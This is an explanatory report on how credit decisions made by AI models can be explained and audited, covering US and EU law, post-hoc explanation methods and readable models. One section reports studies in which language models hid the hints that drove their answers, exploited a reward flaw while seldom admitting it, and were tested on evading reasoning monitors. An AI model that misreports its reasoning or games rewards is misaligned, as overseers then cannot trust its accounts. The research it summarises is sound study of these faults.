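The criticism also depends on judging which facts should count. Baumann and Rumberger (2018), in *State of the Art in Fair ML*, describe formal equality of opportunity, under which people who are alike in all relevant respects have the same chance. Its weakness is that someone has to define "relevant". They note that people once used pseudo-science to claim that minorities were less capable, a claim that could serve as a reason to exclude them. Substantive equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and ambition can achieve the same things in life, so it also considers disadvantages that began at birth.

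The lender that relies on existing debt might satisfy the formal standard but fail the substantive one. A regulator cannot settle the disagreement between these standards by reading the model, but the people affected need to know that debt causes the gap before they can argue about whether it should.

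## What reasons must a lender give, and who can check them?

American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit since the 1970s, long before lenders used neural networks. Credit is a good test of auditability because regulators and courts have had decades to work out what counts as a reason and who may check it.

### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through Regulation B. A lender that takes "adverse action" against an applicant must give a statement of its reasons or tell the applicant how to get one. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, and worsening an account's terms, unless the change affects nearly all accounts of that kind. The duty covers both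 business and personal loans. An informal request can count as an application. For example, the CFPB says a lender has refused an application if it tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

The reasons must be specific, so it is not enough to write that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or scored too low. They must also be the principal reasons, though the CFPB sets no fixed number. Finally, they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which means the law requires them to be faithful to the decision. In the terms of the ISO/IEC draft standard, the lender must give a rationale and not just a justification.

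However, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* by the trade association America's Credit Unions. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant refused under the invented scorecard could therefore receive a notice that lists "debt ratio" and "late payments" but doesn't mention that a debt ratio of 0.1 would have led to approval.

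When a lender relies on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Listing those factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires the reasons for the lender's own decision.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) confirmed in circular 2022-03 that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, notes that this applied even when a lender could not accurately identify the reasons for its model's decisions. A lender could not excuse a vague notice by calling its model a black box.

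The CFPB publishes a sample form that lists common reasons for refusal. In Circular 2023-03, it warned that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the nearest reason on the form when the real one is missing (CFPB, 2024). If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes that profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods. The bureau thought such detail especially important for complex models, because applicants may not expect a lender to use this kind of data.

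The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the bureau said it might later reissue some of the guidance it withdrew that day.

The legal duty to give specific and accurate reasons survived the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B; the circulars were statements of policy. The warning against ticking the closest factor comes from an appendix to Regulation B. The regulation's official commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if an applicant may not see how they relate to repaying a loan. By withdrawing the circulars, the bureau removed its view of how these rules apply to professions and shopping habits, along with its signal to other enforcers, but a court could still reach the same conclusions.

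### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised liability for disparate impact under its "effects test". A lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The practice was lawful if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. On 22 April 2026 the bureau published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removed the test. Since 21 July, Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

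The bureau argued mainly from the wording of the lending Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect", and the bureau found no comparable phrase in the Act. The Federal Reserve had relied only on congressional committee reports when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. The bureau also worried that lenders would take race into account to avoid gaps between groups, and that doing so might be unconstitutional. It added that liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit.

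Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics replied that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in 1971, and that the Senate committee had named that case as a guide to the lending Act. They added that in 2015 the Court accepted such claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The bureau answered that a nearby exemption in that Act, for property appraisers, makes sense only if disparate-impact claims exist, and that the lending Act has no equivalent. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that fifty years of consistent interpretation are unlikely to have been a mistake. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the lending Act allows disparate-impact claims.

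Critics also told the bureau that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The bureau replied that neutral criteria remain unlawful if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming a group. But the lender whose model learned to rely on postcode may not have intended to do either. Its approval figures could have been grounds for a claim under the effects test, but an examiner would now need evidence of the lender's intent. The model's weights contain no record of that, though emails, design notes and the date on which staff learned of the gap in approvals might provide evidence.

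The rule is in force while two lawsuits proceed. Fair-housing groups and two companies filed the first in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, which expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the bureau may well win there. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit in October, with lawyers from NCLC and another group (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction as the bureau, including the Federal Trade Commission, which stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

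The rule did not change the lender's duty to give refused applicants an accurate notice of the reasons. But a notice that correctly lists "postcode" as a reason may no longer help the applicant win a federal claim.

### State enforcement and the Earnest settlement

Disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws. New Jersey adopted its own rules on disparate impact in December 2025. The law firm Steptoe advises lenders that their legal risk has moved to state enforcement and private lawsuits.

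States can take action against lenders. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used AI models in its lending. Earnest denies the allegations. The settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, gives the details.

Earnest's first model for student loan refinancing applications was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen. Until September 2017, one input was the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The state alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects.

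The state also alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate notices. Staff who refused an application had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational inputs that the models used. When the real reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest later introduced a program to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the application, "without insight" into its decision.

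A readable scorecard would not have prevented the first of these failures. Even if someone at Earnest had known exactly how many points an applicant lost because of a college's default rate, the notice could still have given a different reason. A notice's accuracy depends on every step between the model and the letter, including the menu of reasons.

The settlement requires Earnest to adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice. Earnest must keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results, and keep records of its decisions for four years. The state can request the underlying data. These terms bind only Earnest, and the settlement does not define "interpretable", so the state and Earnest could disagree over whether, for example, a large collection of decision trees qualifies.

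### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A lender may make such decisions if a contract requires them or the applicant has consented, but the applicant can then ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. The applicant also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

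Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave these words practical force. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would have been responsible for a decision that only SCHUFA could explain, and SCHUFA would have owed the applicant nothing.

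The second case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For the invented scorecard, this could mean telling the applicant how much a lower debt ratio would have raised the estimated chance of repayment, which American law does not require a lender to do.

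The EU's AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, which adds duties for the companies that build and use these systems. Developers must prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give lenders enough information to interpret the system's output. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

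Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The GDPR rights already bind lenders and credit agencies, regardless of this timetable.

### What an auditor must see

An auditor with access only to outputs can submit applications and observe the results, or study past decisions. Either way, the auditor can measure approval gaps between groups if each applicant's group is known or can be estimated. The auditor can also test some of the lender's stated reasons. For example, if a notice lists late payments as a reason, the auditor can submit the same application without them and see whether the score rises.

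For a simple model, outputs can reveal even more. Suppose the lender keeps the invented scorecard secret but returns an exact probability *p* for each application. An auditor who knows the three inputs and the general form of the model can calculate *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An imaginary applicant with zero for every input gives *z* = 2. Changing only the number of late payments to one gives 1.2, changing only the debt ratio to 1 gives −1, and changing only the average account age to ten years gives 3. The auditor can work out the whole formula from these four queries. If the lender returned only approvals and refusals, the auditor would need many more queries. No comparable shortcut exists for a large neural network.

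Anyone checking a lender needs documents and data to establish whether the model under test is the one used to refuse someone last March, and why the lender chose its inputs, because outputs cannot show either. Training records can show which applicants the data left out, and a dated model inventory can identify the version in use. In the Earnest case, the drop-down menu was essential evidence that test applications to the model alone would not have revealed. Documents can mislead, though, if nobody compares them with what staff did. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification for each new lending criterion, but the state alleged that the officer never received one.

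Access to the model lets an auditor rerun a disputed decision, change one input at a time and confirm which inputs mattered. With a scorecard or a small tree, the auditor can also work out how the rule treats every possible applicant. With a neural network, the auditor can alter the activations and look for hidden signals, but may still be unable to say what the whole model does. In the search for hidden objectives described earlier, tools that used only a model's outputs sometimes did better than tools that used its internals. Internal access also doesn't settle whether the past decisions in the training data were fair.

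Similarly, the AI Act gives authorities full access to documentation and training data but lets them demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. This is a sensible default for routine examinations, but it works less well when an applicant challenges a single refusal, because the lender may have to run the exact model again to settle the dispute.

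### Secret and purchased models

Lenders have some reason to keep their models secret, because competitors can easily copy a published formula and borrowers can easily game it. But if nobody outside the company has seen the formula, an applicant cannot challenge the weights it uses.

Courts and regulators can often resolve this conflict by examining the material in private, which lets them check the model even if the applicant never sees it. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot automatically favour secrecy. The Massachusetts settlement likewise requires the state to keep Earnest's confidential information private.

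A lender that bought its model may be unable to explain it, even internally. American law requires the lender to give reasons. Using another company's model does not excuse it from that duty, according to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. If the seller supplies only a score, the lender cannot write a lawful notice, because "your score was too low" is not a sufficient reason. The lender must get the reasons from the seller and either trust or test them.

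A lender's decisions become harder to check over time if it uses another company's model. Suppose an applicant disputes a refusal eight months later, after the seller has updated the model twice. The lender may have kept the application, but only the seller could have kept the old version of the model. If it did not, nobody can rerun the decision. The lender therefore needs a contract that requires the seller to keep old versions, give reasons for each score and admit an auditor. The SCHUFA ruling helps European applicants by placing a duty directly on the company that calculates the score, but the decision still cannot be rerun if that company has deleted the version it used.

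### Reasons, evidence and understanding

Applicants want reasons they can act on, but an accurate reason may not help them. Someone refused for "length of residence" can only wait. A target, such as cutting a debt ratio to 0.1, gives the applicant something to work towards. Even if nobody understands how a black-box model works, a lender can find such a target by testing changed versions of the application until the model approves one.

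A court needs evidence that could prove the lender wrong. Suppose the scorecard applicant receives a notice listing "late payments" and produces a bank statement showing that the late payment never happened. Correcting the error raises the estimated chance of repayment only to 79%, so the lender would still refuse the loan. To confirm that, the court needs the original inputs, the version of the model that the lender used and someone able to run it. The applicant also needs a way to reopen the decision. The GDPR provides one for fully automated decisions, whereas Regulation B requires a statement of reasons but no human review.

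The law rarely requires anyone to understand the model as a whole. The Earnest settlement comes closest to requiring it. The Court of Justice considers a complex formula a poor explanation to give an applicant. The formula is more useful to a regulator, because applicants can complain only about problems they can see. If a notice left out the default rate of an applicant's college, for example, the applicant had no reason to complain about it.

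## Can an explanation of a black-box model be trusted?

A lender that uses a neural network needs a post-hoc explanation to give its reasons for refusing an applicant, and American law requires those reasons to be accurate. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations are three especially common methods. Each calculates something different, which affects how much anyone should trust its result.

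### How the three methods work

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates a complex model in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Create many random variations of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run the black-box model on each variation and record its output.
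3. Give each variation a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original case and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few inputs. Its parameters are the explanation.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model that someone can query. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Readers could see this fault at once from the explanation, but not from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

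*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random variations also make the explanation uncertain. Two runs on the same application may rank its inputs differently. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model, and they aim instead for faithfulness near the case in question. Even that may be impossible if the model's output changes direction sharply between very similar cases, because a linear model cannot follow the changes.

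Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them in a method called SHAP. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much the expected output moves at each step. The order can matter, so the method averages over every possible order. With *M* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

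φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The term *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a model adds 10 points only if an applicant has both a steady job and savings, and we compare an applicant who has both with someone who has neither. Whichever input is revealed first adds nothing, and the second adds all 10 points, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a contribution of 5. But an applicant who lost the savings would lose all 10 points, so a contribution does not measure what would happen if that input changed.

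The contributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive contributions that meet this condition and two others. One of those two is that an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes to give that input more influence. The computation needed for exact values grows quickly with the number of inputs. Because 20 inputs form more than a million sets, software usually estimates the values.

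Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. In the ideal case, a program searches for the smallest change *v* that reverses the decision:

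minimise ‖*v*‖ such that decision(*x* + *v*) ≠ decision(*x*).

Wachter and colleagues argue that such statements can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, even if nobody explains the model's internal logic. Anyone who can run the model can check whether a statement is true.

### One score, two sets of reasons

Explanations can differ even when the model is simple and every calculation is correct. Suppose a lender computes

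score = 50 + 0.5 × (income in thousands of dollars) − 40 × (debt ratio) − 10 × (postcode flag),

where the flag is 1 for certain postcodes and 0 for the rest. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and a flagged postcode scores 40.

For a linear model with independent inputs, each Shapley contribution is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Someone has to choose which group's average to use. Among all applicants, the average income is 50, the average debt ratio is 0.3 and the average flag is 0.2, since a fifth of them live in flagged postcodes. Among approved applicants, the averages are 60, 0.25 and 0.05.

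| | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 61 | 69.5 |
| Income | −5 | −10 |
| Debt ratio | −8 | −10 |
| Postcode flag | −8 | −9.5 |
| This applicant's score | 40 | 40 |

A letter giving the two largest reasons would list debt ratio and postcode in the first case, but income and debt ratio in the second. An applicant who wanted to challenge the use of postcodes would learn about it only from the first letter. Both columns are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups, so the letter should identify the group used.

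Someone also has to choose which counterfactual to give. If the lender approves scores of 50 or more, this applicant could succeed by earning 60, by cutting the debt ratio to 0.25 or by moving to an unflagged postcode. Earning 50 and cutting the debt ratio to 0.375 would also be enough. To call one of these changes the smallest, someone has to decide how much income is equivalent to a given amount of debt. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change. Their definition holds all other inputs constant, but taking a second job to raise income might also change other facts that a real lender considers.

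### Scrambling the model

For images, a common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A surgical robot's developer might use one to check whether the network identifies the cystic duct from the duct itself or from a clamp beside it. A map that highlights the duct may reassure the developer, but it might have looked the same for a network that had learned nothing.

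In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drawing a new map each time. A scrambled network no longer recognises anything, so its map should change. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, did change, as did maps from a method called GradCAM. But maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was scrambled.

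With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The underlying numbers, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the earlier ones, but a person who only looked at the map could have missed this. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the network at all.

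A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Yet the Guided Backpropagation map for one of them highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) reply that the choice of images may explain some of these failures. If a picture contains one digit on an empty background, a map of any network may highlight the digit, because nothing else is there. They built tasks where they knew what the map should show. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso alone. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one, so the method did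 respond to what the network had learned.

Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a useful explanation must depend on the model. They object that the scrambling test is a weak guide to which method is better, since both methods they studied pass it on suitable tasks. The robot's developer could borrow their approach by training a copy of the network on images in which only the clamp reveals the right answer. If a saliency method failed to highlight the clamp in those images, the developer should not trust it on real operations, though passing this test would not guarantee that the method worked there.

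### When methods disagree

Developers rarely know the right explanation in advance, so many compare several methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

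Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several models and datasets. One dataset described 1,000 German loan applicants using 20 inputs each, and another described criminal defendants using seven. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, possibly because 20 inputs can be ranked in more ways than seven. Their disagreement over neural networks was similar to or greater than their disagreement over logistic regressions. For a neural network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words.

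Agreement also depended on the task. On images divided into patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Two conflicting explanations can both be correct. In the invented score, a gradient gives income a value of +0.5, because earning more raises the score. The Shapley contribution is −5, because this applicant earns less than average. A data scientist who compared only the signs would see a contradiction, but the two methods measure different things. In practice, people often do not know what a method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, and in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to choose.

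### What attributions cannot establish

A refused applicant usually wants to know whether changing something would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot answer this reliably for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. The family consists of methods with two properties:

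- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a chosen set of comparison cases.
- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution is the same as it would be if that input were considered alone.

Suppose a model's only input is the number of open accounts, and it gives 60 points to a reference applicant with two accounts and 70 to an applicant with five. Completeness requires a contribution of +10, whatever scores the model gives to other numbers of accounts. The contribution is therefore the same whether the score is still rising at five accounts, so a sixth would help, or peaked at 75 with four and is now falling, so a sixth would hurt.

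Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a statistical test, in which someone sees only the contributions and must decide between two claims about the model, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Someone who ignored the contributions and rejected the first claim with probability *q* would have a specificity of 1 − *q* and a sensitivity of *q*, which add up to 1. Under the theorem's conditions, no way of reading the contributions guarantees a higher total across all the models in question.

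This is a worst-case result, so SHAP might still do well on the models lenders actually train. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found, in experiments on eight standard datasets, that these methods could fail on average too. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. Plain gradients also remain reliable for very small changes.

Their alternative is to define the question precisely and query the model many times, for instance with a range of debt ratios. This takes more computing than reading a single contribution, but the lender observes what the model does instead of inferring it.

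### When a local explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much someone can learn about a model from an explanation of one decision. They start with the set of all models that might be in use, such as every possible decision tree. Seeing the decision rules out models that would have decided the case differently, and seeing the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different one. They call the explanation informative if it also narrows down how the model might treat a random sample of other cases.

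This is a low standard, since ruling out a single pattern of decisions can be enough. Yet explanations of complex models often fail to meet it:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions | Functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |

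The proofs rely on how flexible complex models are. A very deep tree can match any given explanation in a tiny region around one applicant and treat everyone else differently. The explanation may be accurate for that applicant, but a regulator cannot use it to be certain how the model will treat the next one. Günther and colleagues show that no finite number of explanations solves this problem.

Some explanations do better because they come with a guarantee. If a counterfactual is known to be the closest possible one, every application nearer than that must get the same decision as the original. In practice, the software that finds counterfactuals usually cannot guarantee that they are the closest. Another method, called anchors, states a rule such as "applicants with two late payments and a debt ratio above 0.5 are refused". A rule that holds without exception gives the decision for every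 applicant who meets its conditions, but one that holds for 95% of them is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

These results show that someone who relies on an explanation also needs to know something about the model, such as how deep its trees are or how quickly its output can change. Günther and colleagues recommend supplying that information with the explanation. The results do not show that explanations of a lender's real model are worthless, because such a model has a limited size.

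### The reasoning that language models write out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text is easy to read, and a loan officer could mistake it for a record of how the model reached its decision. Researchers test whether the written reasoning is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it.

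In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and biases of this kind lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks. Their written reasoning supported the wrong answers on other grounds and left out the pattern.

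Models trained to reason at length did better, but still usually failed to mention the hints they used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These percentages may not apply to the much newer models now in use.

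The hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks found the same kind of omission in a task closer to lending. The model's written reasoning never cited race or gender, even when one of them had changed the decision. Such omissions may depend on whether a model needs the written steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards from reasoning that the model uses to work the answer out. Models had difficulty concealing what they were doing when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. But a model can choose the option a hint points to, or turn down a loan application, without writing out any steps. A lender should therefore place little trust in a language model's written reasons unless the lender has changed the facts they mention and seen the decision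 change.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black-box models is a mistaken approach. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates most of what the black box does. If the second model matched the black box in every case, people could use it and discard the original. Since they keep the original, the two must differ somewhere, and the explanation is wrong in those cases. If it is wrong for one person in ten, nobody can be certain who that person is.

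The argument is sound for explanations that are models imitating other models, but it does not apply to every kind of explanation. The statement "You would have been approved with a debt ratio of 0.25" is not a substitute for the lender's model and can be exactly true, but it describes very little of how that model behaves.

A lender can also check whether both models agree on an application, but Rudin points out that two models can agree on every prediction and still use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She suggests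 calling models that imitate another model's output "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Even if she is right about COMPAS, a tool that never uses race can still produce the unequal results discussed earlier.

Her last complaint is that an explanation can be correct and still omit what matters. A saliency map shows which parts of a picture influenced the network's output, but not how the network used them. In one of her examples, the map for classifying a picture as a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for classifying it as a flute.

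### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Rudin recommends using inspectable models for serious decisions. She calls it a myth that such models must predict less accurately, which is the usual objection to them. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, she writes, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions by much more than that. She also reports that three short rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate as COMPAS.

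Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

The evidence on credit is mixed. Rudin, who had worked on financial risk, healthcare and criminal justice, said she had never encountered a serious decision that required a complete black box. But complex models generally did better in Blattner and Spiess's credit-bureau study, probably because a short scorecard cannot use hundreds of inputs.

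Readable models take several forms besides the short scorecard, as Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) show in *Interpretability and Explainability*. Falling rule lists put the highest-risk cases first, so a reader can stop at the first rule that applies. Some programs search for the best scorecard with small whole-number points. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia lost little or no accuracy. A lender that has compared a black box only with logistic regression has therefore not shown that it needs the black box.

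There is also a general reason to expect accurate readable models to exist. For many datasets, a large number of different models make almost equally good predictions. Statisticians call these a Rashomon set, which contains every model *h* that satisfies

error(*h*) ≤ (1 + ε) × error(*h*\*),

where *h*\* is the best model and ε is the tolerated loss. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and ε is 0.01, the set includes every model of the chosen type with an error of up to 20.2%. The larger and more varied the set, the better the chance that it includes a model people can read. But nobody can be sure of this without searching, and finding every such model is feasible only for fairly simple types.

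Two equally accurate models can decide the same loan application differently, so an applicant's refusal may depend on which model the lender happened to choose. A faithful explanation of the chosen model would not reveal this.

Readable models are much less useful when the inputs are pixels, sound or free text. A short formula based on the brightness of individual pixels could not find the cystic duct, and a scorecard cannot replace a general-purpose language model. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. For instance, a network might support its decision by comparing a new image with past cases. A surgeon could then judge whether the cases were relevant, but would still not know how the network measured their similarity to the new image.

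Commercial interests also favour black boxes. Rudin notes that a company charging for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a simple published model instead. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, whom Guillaud (2026) quotes in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, agrees that nobody will pay for a list of a few conditions they could apply in their head. He suggests that lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Such a law would suit lending decisions better than surgical ones, though someone would have to decide how hard a lender must look for an interpretable model before claiming that none is good enough.

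### Unequal explanations

People can receive the same decision but different reasons for it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two approved loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. In the explanations, debt counts more heavily against one applicant and income counts more heavily in favour of the other. Popoola and Sheppard propose that people with the same relevant facts should have the same chance of receiving any given explanation, whatever their group.

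A violation of this rule is hard to interpret because the model may reason differently about the two groups, or the explanation method may be less accurate for one of them. A model's owner can also produce explanations that hide discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair, so an auditor should not treat an explanation that shows no discrimination as proof of fairness.

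Inspectable models can themselves create inequality if they handle only some cases. Hybrid models apply a short list of rules to the people those rules cover and use a black box for everyone else. For example, a lender might approve anyone with no late payments and accounts more than ten years old, and use a neural network for the rest. Recent immigrants, whose accounts are all new, would then never get a decision whose reasoning they could inspect.

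In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps in models trained on data about reoffending, income and employment. For each group, they calculated the share of people whose decisions came from the readable rules, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. Several gaps were close to 1.0, meaning the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. Gaps were usually largest when the rules and the black box each handled a substantial share of cases. On the reoffending data, one of the four methods generally gave African-American defendants readable decisions less often than other groups.

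When the researchers limited the gap to 0.05 during training, it also shrank on new data, with little loss of accuracy and only slightly longer lists of rules. Differences in predictions between groups often shrank too. However, the limit had no clear effect on a second problem. Among equally accurate hybrid models, some would give a person a readable decision and others would send the same person to the black box.

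## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

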